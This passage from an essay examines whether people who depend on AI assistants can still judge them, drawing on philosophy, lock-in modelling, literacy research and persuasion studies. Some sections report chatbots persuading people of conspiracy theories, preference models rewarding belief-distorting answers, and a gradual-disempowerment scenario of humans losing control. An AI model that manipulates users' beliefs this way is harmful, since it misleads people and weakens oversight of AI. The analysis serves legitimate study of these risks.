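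Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic. For example, someone who checks her memory against a diary relies on memory to know that the diary is hers.

He did not think this was a disaster. If people may trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, they can use what they see to justify the belief that their eyes are reliable. Such an argument can make explicit what they already took for granted, but it cannot persuade anyone who seriously doubts the conclusion. Nor can anyone defend every belief used in the argument, because sooner or later they will have to rely on the one they set out to prove.

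By 1993 Alston was less content with the view that a source can be used to show its own reliability if it is in fact reliable. He pointed out that the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball, which would also have an excellent record if the gazer used the ball to check it. He wrote that this answer gives people "a stone instead of bread", because they want to know which sources to trust.

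Some circular checks are still useful, however, because they can expose inconsistent errors. If people's eyes erred at random, trees and tables would keep changing shape, and people would notice. They would also notice if an assistant contradicted itself from one day to the next. But these checks would miss a mistake the assistant made every time, such as ignoring anyone who did not speak.

### Why a technology might face a stricter test

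One reason to demand a non-circular defence of an assistant, even if nobody can give one for eyesight, is that people can do without the assistant. Alston used a similar idea in 1993 to defend ordinary perception, arguing that people have no alternative to the practices most firmly rooted in their lives, which they could give up "only with extreme difficulty if at all". A council that can cancel its assistant's contract at a month's notice does have an alternative, so it needs better evidence for relying on the assistant.

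Dependence undermines this answer. If a technology deserved trust just because it was hard to give up, a council could make its assistant trustworthy by dismissing the clerks. The test would become easier to pass as dependence deepened, which is the opposite of what the critics want.

But being unable to give something up is only a reason to keep using it, not evidence that it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to Alston's argument. A sceptic could accept all of Alston's argument and still deny that the senses are reliable. Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, also concludes that the argument fails, and Alston had abandoned it by 2005.

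A better reason for the stricter test is that a technology is usually not a basic source. Nobody can check perception as a whole against independent evidence, but the clerk can check the assistant by telephoning residents and asking whether they got to speak. It would be odd to exempt the assistant from such a check because perception can't have one. This reason, too, weakens if the other evidence disappears. The new town has no minutes from before the assistant, and if its residents came to remember meetings only through the assistant's summaries, the assistant would be close to a basic source on its own performance.

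Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, suggests another reason. People may be entitled to trust their own faculties without first having grounds to think them reliable, but they need such grounds before they trust an outside source, such as a gauge or another person. If so, Roxanne went wrong on the first morning, when she believed the gauge without such grounds. Barnett only sketches this proposal, and it requires a clear line between people and their tools. Philosophers who count a notebook as part of its user's mind would reject that line. On their view, years of dependence might turn an outside source into something like a faculty.

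### What a dependent user's approval is worth

An outside source's claim to be reliable can be evidence that it is. Barnett imagines that Carol visits an island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. She thinks each islander is equally likely to be either. If one islander tells her that another is a knight, her confidence that the other is a knight should rise to three quarters. If he tells her that he himself is a knight, her confidence that he is should rise only to two thirds. A knight would certainly say so, but a fool would say so half the time, and whenever a fool is wrong about himself, he says he is a knight.

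If the islander might also be a knave, who always answers wrongly, and all three possibilities are equally likely, his praise of himself should not raise her overall trust in him. Similarly, if a tool would rate itself acceptable whether or not it is, its rating is no evidence that it is acceptable. A council that wants evidence about such a tool might ask the people who use it.

Nadia, a planning officer, uses the tool every day. Suppose that when the council asks her to assess it, she copies the tool's assessment of itself with probability *c*. Otherwise she judges independently and is right 80% of the time.

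If the tool is acceptable, she will approve of it when she copies, and also when she judges independently and gets it right. The probability of this is *c* + 0.8(1 − *c*). If the tool is unacceptable, she will approve of it when she copies, and also when she judges independently and gets it wrong, which has probability *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier her approval is if the tool is acceptable than if it is not:

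(*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*))

To update its opinion, the council multiplies its earlier odds that the tool is acceptable by this ratio. If it thought the tool equally likely to be acceptable or not, the odds were 1 to 1. A ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 1, or 80% confidence.

| Probability of copying (*c*) | Approves if acceptable | Approves if unacceptable | Likelihood ratio | Council's confidence |
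|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | about 1.07 | 52% |

When Nadia judges for herself, she is as accurate in the last row as in the first. But the council can no longer learn much from her approval, because she would probably have given it anyway. She may not be able to tell the council how often she copies, since people who adopt an assistant's answer can come to regard it as their own.

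Her disapproval, by contrast, would be equally informative at any value of *c* below 1. She can disapprove only when she judges for herself, so she is four times as likely to disapprove if the tool is unacceptable as if it is acceptable. Her disapproval would reduce the council's confidence in the tool from 50% to 20%. But with *c* at 0.9, she would object to an unacceptable tool only 8% of the time. A council should therefore take a dependent user's complaint seriously, but should not be reassured if she doesn't complain.

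Asking more users helps less than it seems to, because users of one tool share its omissions and so do not usually copy independently. If ten officers each copied with probability 0.5, independently of one another, and all ten approved, the ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the council would be 98% confident. If instead there is an even chance that all ten copy or that none do, the ratio for ten approvals is only about 1.1, and the council's confidence is 53%, which is lower than the 60% it would get from Nadia alone. Ten people judging independently would all approve of an acceptable tool only about 11% of the time, so when they are unanimous, the most likely explanation is that they copied.

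### Approval on reflection

People often approve of something hastily, so it seems reasonable to ask whether they would still approve on reflection. Sharma and colleagues reason similarly when they worry about an assistant distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions, because any of these distortions can lead people to do things they later regret.

This test works when people do the reflecting themselves. Suppose reflection alone reduced Nadia's probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.1. Her approval would then raise the council's confidence to about 75%, instead of 60%. But suppose she spends the weekend discussing the question with the assistant, which lists the considerations, answers her doubts and helps her write up her conclusion. If this raises her probability of copying to 0.9, her approval is weaker evidence than it was on Friday. It will look stronger, because she now has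 a page of reasons and feels surer of them.

Assistants can criticise themselves, and a good one might give Nadia useful objections she had never considered. On Barnett's island a knight would never say that he was a fool, so an islander who says he is one must be one. An assistant's admissions are less reliable, because one trained to sound modest might admit to faults it does not have. Still, Nadia will generally learn more by asking for the best case against the assistant than by asking whether it is any good. She cannot assume that the case is complete, though, because an assistant that missed the resident who never got to speak will not list that omission among its failings.

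Titelbaum's account of no-lose investigations suggests that Nadia should ask, before she begins, whether anything she might find would lead her to disapprove. If she plans to put every criticism to the assistant and accept its reply, nothing will, so she has no reason to spend the weekend investigating.

Philosophers could define reflection as ideal reflection, free from the tool's influence. The test would then give better answers, but nobody could run it by asking Nadia. Even after a month away from the assistant, she would, like Daniel, be judging her new values by those same values.

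### Training AI on the approval of people it has influenced

Companies that develop AI systems also ask users what they think and use the answers to change the systems. They first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it, partly by using people's judgements of its answers. A common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and to reward the language model for giving those answers. Developers now also train models on material generated from written principles, but according to Sharma and colleagues human feedback is still central. This creates a feedback loop in which people's judgements change the answers that people judge next.

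1. A model answers people's questions, and its answers influence what they think is good.
2. Those people rate the model's answers.
3. The developer treats the ratings as independent evidence about which answers are good, and trains the next model on them.
4. The next model gives more answers of that kind, which influence people further.

The mistake is in the third step, where the developer gives full weight to approval that the model helped produce. If an assistant has led councillors to believe that short meetings are good, they will approve of answers that shorten meetings, and the developer will conclude that councillors value short meetings.

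The ratings may mislead even before the loop starts, since users tended to approve of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as risky. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. The researchers suggest that developers may be relying too much on what people like in the short term, but they also consider that people may really want to defer.

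### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) investigate where such a loop leads in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define lock-in as a state in which some set of beliefs or values is dominant and persistent, while the alternatives have dwindled or vanished. They predict that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly shift. On questions with no objective truth, they fear that people will settle on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery.

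In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a rough measurement and tells the AI her current estimate and her confidence in it. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with her own measurements. She treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier report. She therefore counts her own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from her inflated confidence.

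Let λ₁ be the trust the AI places in each user and λ₂ the trust each user places in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means reducing it to a tenth. If each of the *N* − 1 users reports one unit of confidence, the AI receives (*N* − 1)λ₁ units, and each user gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this number is greater than 1, users get back more confidence than they reported, and the amount grows every round. New measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so they cannot outweigh it, and the group stays close to whatever the early reports suggested. When the number is less than 1, the returned confidence shrinks every round and the group finds the truth.

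With 100 users, lock-in requires only that the trust on each side be slightly above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues ran the model fifteen times with this product set at 1.1, and the group settled on a wrong value every time. With the product at 0.9, the group moved towards the truth.

The threshold looks low partly because the model lets the AI add up its users' confidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI instead averaged its users' reports, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the number would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the AI's statements more weight than their face value.

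The proof also does not show how wrong the group will be. If a hundred users begin with independent errors, the average of their first reports may be close to the truth, and locking it in would do little harm. The danger is greater when people initially err in the same direction, as they did in societies where nearly everyone accepted slavery. The model leaves out conversations between users, and the researchers name other factors that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion.

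Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in words. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played users with opinions on topics from an online debating forum, including whether a falling population would be good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that the users believed to be an expert, although it got its opinions from them. The users started in two camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held much the same view. The simulation shows how lock-in might happen, which was its only purpose. But the simulated users had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and real people may change their views less readily.

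Evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. After the release of new GPT versions trained on newer human data, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. Qiu and colleagues consider this the first real-world evidence of the loop. In some cases, however, the range grew over time, perhaps because users had found more things to do with the models. A release can also change who uses a model and for what. If a new version is much better at programming, more people will ask it about programming, and users' messages will become more alike without any change in their values.

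Research on recommendation systems, which Qiu and colleagues regard as the closest comparison, should also make people cautious. Some randomised trials have found that these systems trap users in echo chambers, but other studies have not, and reviewers have yet to reach a firm conclusion.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe feedback across a whole society. They argue that people could lose control of their future through many small improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

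1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
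5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since companies can use economic power to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Much of this concerns power, and people can lose power while still judging well. But the fifth step also threatens their judgement. Alston observed that checking one source of belief against a second, and the second against the first, only makes the circle larger. Voters are supposed to check on companies through the state. If the companies shape what voters hear and what the state measures, the voters' approval is partly the companies' doing. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich while losing influence. Output would be growing quickly, so anyone who judged the economy by its growth would think nothing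 was wrong.

The paper supports these claims mainly with reasoning about incentives. It cites figures for the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and the share paid for labour stayed near 60% for over a century. These figures show how much the economy has relied on people, but not what would happen if it no longer relied on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that the influence people have by being needed is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it.

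States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, as the argument would predict. Norway earns a lot from oil and gas and its government still answers to voters, though the country was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for people's labour, at least for some decades and while they are still made up of people.

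The argument relies heavily on competition, since Kulveit and colleagues expect rivals to displace anyone who insists on keeping humans in charge. This is plausible for a trading firm, which loses money if it decides more slowly than others, but less plausible for a town council, whose members can read their own files without putting it out of business.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption. The later stages do seem to need this, because they require machines that can replace people at nearly everything. The earlier stages may need much less. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses values their human members do not hold, important work could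 drift away from people's values without any further advance in AI.

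## The case that information technology strengthens moral reasoning

Grant, Postman and Weizenbaum made their case against modern technology in books, and they learned much of it from older books. Defenders of information technology can reply that people's ability to criticise it comes partly from writing, an information technology they have depended on for centuries. If so, dependence has improved people's judgement about ultimate values at least once, and it is not generally true that dependence impairs this judgement.

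### Writing and the criticism of inherited values

The best-known version of this reply comes from *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt. The paper begins by describing how people hand down beliefs without writing. Tellers adjust a story to their listeners, and everyone forgets the parts that no longer fit. Around 1900, people in Gonja, in what is now northern Ghana, said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each of its divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared and people said he had five sons, a change that only written records revealed.

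A written story stays the same when its readers' beliefs change. The Greeks wrote down Homer's poems between about 750 and 650 BC, and within a century or two some readers found the gods in them hard to respect. Xenophanes complained that these gods did everything people consider disgraceful, and proposed a supreme god unlike human beings. Hecataeus called the stories of the Greeks ridiculous and wrote down what he thought was true. Later critics could build on their objections. Goody and Watt accept that people without writing can be sceptical too, but think their scepticism remains personal and does not accumulate.

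Writing may also have made values easier to examine. Goody and Watt suggest that in speech people hardly think of "justice" or "good" apart from the sentence and the occasion. A reader can look at such a word on its own and ask what it means wherever it occurs. Plato pursues this question about justice through the ten books of the *Republic*, and Goody and Watt doubt that anyone could have composed or fully understood such a complex argument by ear. This is their most important claim here, because asking what justice is, apart from any particular quarrel, is reasoning about an ultimate value.

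Walter Ong, an American literary scholar and Jesuit priest, argued that print changed consciousness itself, so that people came to see themselves as individuals distinct from their community (Cole and Cole, 2006, *Rethinking the Goody Myth*). He also thought that people in an oral culture have to keep repeating what they know or lose it, which leaves little room for experiment, and that writing preserves this knowledge and frees the mind for speculation. Ong therefore agreed with Thamus that writing would relieve people of remembering, but he thought they gained by it.

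The evidence for all this is thin. Goody and Watt call their generalisations tentative and doubt that anyone can fully settle how much the alphabet contributed. Greece also had reviving trade, loosely organised politics and papyrus from Egypt. Elsewhere, writing often reinforced tradition. The Hebrews had an alphabet for about six centuries before ordinary people could consult a generally recognised text of the Torah. Cole and Cole conclude that Goody never believed literacy changes societies by itself, although many readers thought he did. Some critics argue that the theory fails once he concedes so much to circumstances. That seems too harsh, because literacy could still contribute to these changes even if it needs other conditions to do so.

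Goody and Watt also describe what literacy failed to do. James Mill believed that all would be gained if the whole population learned to read and could hear every opinion. Most people in Western countries did learn to read, but the gains fell well short of what he expected. One reason is that people can easily avoid books, whereas a shepherd on an old Icelandic farm had to spend his evenings listening to whatever literature interested the farmer.

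### The Vai script

Most people learn to read at school, so researchers who compare readers with non-readers are usually also comparing schooled people with unschooled people. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof schoolchildren in Senegal were better than unschooled children at sorting pictures in several ways and explaining how they had done it. She linked this to written language, but the schoolchildren had learned many other things in class.

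Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier and passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Between a fifth and a quarter of the men could read and write it. Scribner and Cole gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those in earlier research. People with more schooling did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read at all.

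The researchers then looked at how people used the Vai script. Readers wrote letters, kept accounts and recorded who had brought which gifts to a funeral. To test whether writing letters had taught these readers anything, Scribner and Cole showed people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who knew the script gave far more information than men who did not, whether they explained the game in person or dictated a letter. Those who knew the script nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, as Vai letter writers begin by stating their purpose.

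Reading the script had an equally specific effect. Vai writers leave no spaces between words and do not mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. When the researchers played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers understood them better than anyone else, but readers had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words.

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is a set of practices, each of which develops the skills it uses. Their results count against Ong's idea that writing transforms the mind in general, but they are less relevant to Xenophanes, because none of the tasks required people to criticise a value and few Vai readers used the script for anything like philosophy. Scribner and Cole expected that people who practised analysing texts critically might become more analytical. The Greeks may therefore have become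 better at criticising their values because they used writing to do it.

This result supports Vallor's view that people develop the skills they practise, but it also means that information technology can provide the practice. A council that used its assistant to find the strongest objections to its plans, and then argued about them, might get better at arguing. If it used the assistant only to produce speaking notes, its members would probably get better at writing requests to the assistant rather than at arguing.

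### Criticism without writing

The Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka set out to show that people had criticised inherited values without needing writing. His interviews with people whom their communities considered wise are the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*. One interviewee, Paul Mbuya Akoko, examined communalism, a value his own Luo community lived by, and corrected a flattering account of it. He said that it did not mean generously giving property away. A man with cattle distributed them among families who had none, and these families looked after the animals and drank the milk, but the cattle remained his.

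Oruka distinguished such thinkers from those who could recite their people's beliefs in great detail but did not question them. The philosopher Peter Bodunrin objected that people who can think philosophically do not amount to a tradition of organised, systematic reflection. Oruka replied that thoughts can be philosophical even if nobody writes them down or remembers them.

Akoko's example supports Oruka's claim that people can criticise their values without writing, although Akoko lived in a country that already had schools, churches and newspapers. The example does not refute Goody and Watt's narrower claim that writing helps criticism accumulate. Philosophers in other countries, for instance, can discuss Akoko's view of cattle because Oruka published it.

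### Print, broadcasting and moral concern

Defenders of print also credit it with extending people's moral concern to strangers. The British campaign against the slave trade is one of the best-documented examples. A committee formed in London in 1787 and distributed pamphlets, testimony and pictures. In 1789 it published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 482 people packed into its decks. The ship had carried even more people, over 600, on an earlier voyage. In the same year Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement, which went through many editions. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures, and in 1807 it banned the trade.

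Most of the people who signed had never seen a slave ship, and without print few of them would have known how the captives travelled. So part of the change was in what people knew, and they applied to it a concern about cruelty they already had. But some readers also seem to have begun to give moral weight to people they had disregarded. The historian Lynn Hunt argued in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that novels had prepared readers for this. She thought that people who had wept over the letters of a servant girl in Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* had practised imagining the inner lives of people of another rank.

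It is hard to show how much of this was due to print. The historian Seymour Drescher compared Britain with the Netherlands, which had high literacy and a flourishing book trade but no comparable mass movement, and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. Quakers had opposed slavery for a century before the campaign, and enslaved people's revolts changed the debate. Planters also published pamphlets defending the trade, and newspapers carried advertisements for the recapture of people who had escaped slavery. At most, print seems to have given the campaign's organisers a reach they could not otherwise have had.

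Radio offers better evidence about cause, because hills block its signal in some places and not others, more or less by accident. In a 2014 study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive a station urging Hutus to kill Tutsis with similar villages that could not. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the violence to the broadcasts, which shows that a new medium can also narrow moral concern.

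In a study published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a Rwandan radio drama about reconciliation. She randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to either that drama or one about health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change what they thought other people considered acceptable, and they became more willing to voice disagreement. That willingness improves the conditions for moral reasoning, because people who say what they think can correct each other, though the study did not show that anyone's values improved.

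### The extended mind

All these arguments treat technology as something outside people that makes them better or worse at thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers instead proposed, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that the environment can play such an active part in a person's thinking that it counts as part of the mind.

*Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells Clark and Chalmers's main example. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a memory impairment, so he looks up the address he wrote in the notebook he always carries. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. Philosophers call the underlying idea the parity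 principle. *From computers to cultivation* explains that, under this principle, an outside resource counts as part of a thinking process if it plays a role equivalent to one the brain would play. Others add that a resource can also count because it does something the brain cannot do well, as pencil and paper do when someone multiplies large numbers.

Applied to dependence, the argument runs as follows.

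1. A tool that someone uses reliably and without a second thought can be part of that person's mind.
2. People's judgement is as good as the judgement their whole mind produces.
3. So to assess how well someone judges, researchers should test that person with the tool.

If this is right, the experiments in which Liu and colleagues took away an AI and then gave people more fraction problems measured the wrong thing. Taking away the AI would be like removing part of Inga's brain before testing her judgement. The councillor who needs the assistant to find the mention of the market on page 140 would be a good judge as long as the two of them reliably found it together.

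Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which maintains that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, people who worry about AI replacing their minds have forgotten that human minds have always included more than the brain. Clark also discusses the board game Go, in which professionals began to play more original moves after a computer program beat the best human players in 2016. Researchers who analysed millions of moves found that the quality of human play had improved as well. The players had learned from the program and could use what they had learned when playing without it. Clark does not think every combination of person and machine works well, and he wants people to learn which ones to trust.

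Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that AI is becoming part of people's minds but consider it riskier than a notebook. Earlier tools mostly supported one function at a time, such as memory or calculation. Generative AI also explains, compares alternatives and recommends one. Gutoreva and colleagues would leave goals and value judgements to people, and have AI supply reasons, sources and signs of its uncertainty. They think the danger comes from delegating to AI without such a structure. They argue for this division of labour in a position paper and do not test whether people keep to it.

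### When people judge the tool itself

Clark and Chalmers's argument works best when there is a clear test of success. Otto's notebook works if he gets to the museum, and a Go player's new move is good if it helps to win. The council has no such test for whether its assistant has made the town's government better. Even if the second step is right that judgement is as good as the whole mind makes it, people would still need to know what counts as good judgement about the town.

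The argument also conflicts with itself. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he automatically accepts what it says. If he checked every entry against a map, it would be more like a reference book. By the same condition, the better the assistant qualified as part of the councillors' minds, the less they would be in the habit of questioning it. Accepting an address automatically is sensible, but members reviewing the assistant need to question what it tells them. If they didn't, the council and assistant together would be like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge by looking at the gauge.

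The council would still need such a review if the assistant were called part of its mind, because people often have good reason to examine parts of their own minds. Someone who has for years taken a drug that affects her mood, for example, can reasonably ask whether she should keep taking it. She would be wise to ask her sister too, and to remember what she was like before she started.

So the idea of the extended mind is a good reply to the complaint that people cannot do things unaided, but not to the complaint that they can no longer assess the tools that help them.

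### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Some of the strongest experimental evidence that AI can improve people's reasoning comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave their evidence for it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, at the time one of OpenAI's best models, which the researchers had instructed to change their minds. The others talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

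The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false. The chatbot did not reduce belief in the few conspiracies that had really happened. These results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to the specific evidence they believed. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would hardly affect such beliefs because people hold them to meet emotional needs.

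Two studies in 2025 looked at why the dialogues worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it stopped being effective when it could not use facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the dialogues worked about as well. People therefore seem to have responded to the information rather than to any special authority of a machine. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, by contrast, advice worked equally well without an argument.

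Later studies found that chatbots can also mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version without safeguards was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. People rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a second conversation could undo the increase in belief. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less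 accurate.

Nearly all of this concerns facts. Researchers could check the chatbot's claims about whether the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example. Better factual beliefs do improve moral judgement, because someone who wrongly thinks a vaccine is a plot will act on a good concern for children in a harmful way. In Howell's terms, the help is empirical, and the participants did not need to reconsider anything they valued for its own sake.

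### Group statements that an AI drafts

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied questions closer to values in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate agreements come from free and rational discussion. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, small groups considered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

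Each participant first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted several statements meant to express the group's common position, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best predicted support across the group. Participants criticised this statement, the system drafted new versions in response, and the group chose between them.

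Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative. The groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to what dissenters had said. Groups also moved closer together in a later virtual citizens' assembly, whose participants were chosen to resemble the British population.

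A statement everyone can accept might express a shared value that people had not noticed, or it might be vague enough to hide their disagreement. Suppose two members of a group think 16-year-olds have a right to vote, and three think voters need more life experience. All five might endorse a statement that young people deserve a greater say without learning why the others rank fairness and experience as they do, and they would disagree again as soon as someone proposed a law. The participants in the experiment never talked to each other directly, so they could not ask about each other's reasons. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people find a compromise, which is valuable in politics, but people can compromise without reasoning better about ultimate values.

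In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would help to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was strongest among those who already distrusted AI. A council that used an AI mediator might reach agreement more easily partly because the people most likely to object had not taken part.

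### AI tutors and ethics classes

A tutor could help people reason about values without steering them towards agreement, as Lara and Deckers hope their Socratic assistant would. But the best-known trials of AI tutors concern subjects with accepted answers. In a 2025 study by Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard students took some physics lessons with an AI tutor at home and others in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to lead students through each problem step by step and had given it correct solutions, which nobody could do for a question such as whether to eat meat.

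An experiment with human teachers gives some idea of what an ethics tutor might achieve. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in large philosophy classes at an American university. Some read and discussed an article against eating factory-farmed meat, while the others discussed giving to charity. Later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating such meat was wrong, compared with 29% of the second. In anonymous records of campus purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and did not change in the second.

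An hour or so of argument can therefore affect what people think is right and even what they eat for lunch. But the researchers measured movement towards one conclusion, and a skilful advertisement might have produced the same results. If an AI tutor also produced them, that would show only that it was as influential as the class. To find out whether the tutor had taught students to reason, researchers could ask those who had given up meat to make the best case for eating it, then ask friends who still ate meat whether that case reflected their own views.

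## Independent checks: breaks from use, non-users and older traditions

Friends who still eat meat can judge the students' case because the ethics class did not change their minds. A council that wants to know whether its assistant has been good for the town needs a similar independent check, meaning evidence about the technology's worth that does not depend on the technology or on values it has shaped. Perhaps nobody alive could provide such a check on writing, since even people who cannot read live under written laws. An AI assistant is easier to check because some people can stop using it for a while, others have never used it, and some moral traditions are much older than computers.

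### Four weeks without Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Americans to stop using Facebook, and they published the results in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They first asked users how much money they would want for giving it up for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the users who had asked for less than $102 and paid them $102 to deactivate their accounts until the midterm elections. About 1,600 people completed the study, including those who kept using Facebook.

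The people who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations.

The researchers then asked people how much they would want to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. Those who had just gone without it asked for up to 14% less than those who had kept it. Several weeks after they got their accounts back, they were still using the app about a fifth less.

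We would expect this if habit had led people to overrate Facebook. But a break might also produce an adaptive preference, as when Aesop's fox thought less of the grapes once he couldn't have them. The lasting drop in use counts against this explanation, because people still used Facebook less once they could return to it. Even so, 14% is a small change. Either dependence had not distorted people's valuations much, or four weeks away removed only a little of the distortion.

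Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off it for the first week only. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

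Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Women under 25 gained more than others from leaving Instagram (0.111), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27.

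Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared using these platforms with using other apps, rather than with time away from the phone.

Neither experiment included the most dependent users, such as someone who would not give up Instagram for a thousand dollars, and these are the people the critics worry about. The researchers also admitted only people who would accept $25 a week to stay off the platform, and fewer than 1% of those they invited completed the experiment. Several of the researchers on the 2020 experiment worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

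Allcott and colleagues report people's moods, but not what people thought the platforms were worth after the break. A man might feel slightly happier without Facebook and still think he ought to go back, because a sick cousin posts her news there. The break doesn't settle whether he is right, because he still has to weigh his mood against his duty to his cousin.

### When everyone leaves together

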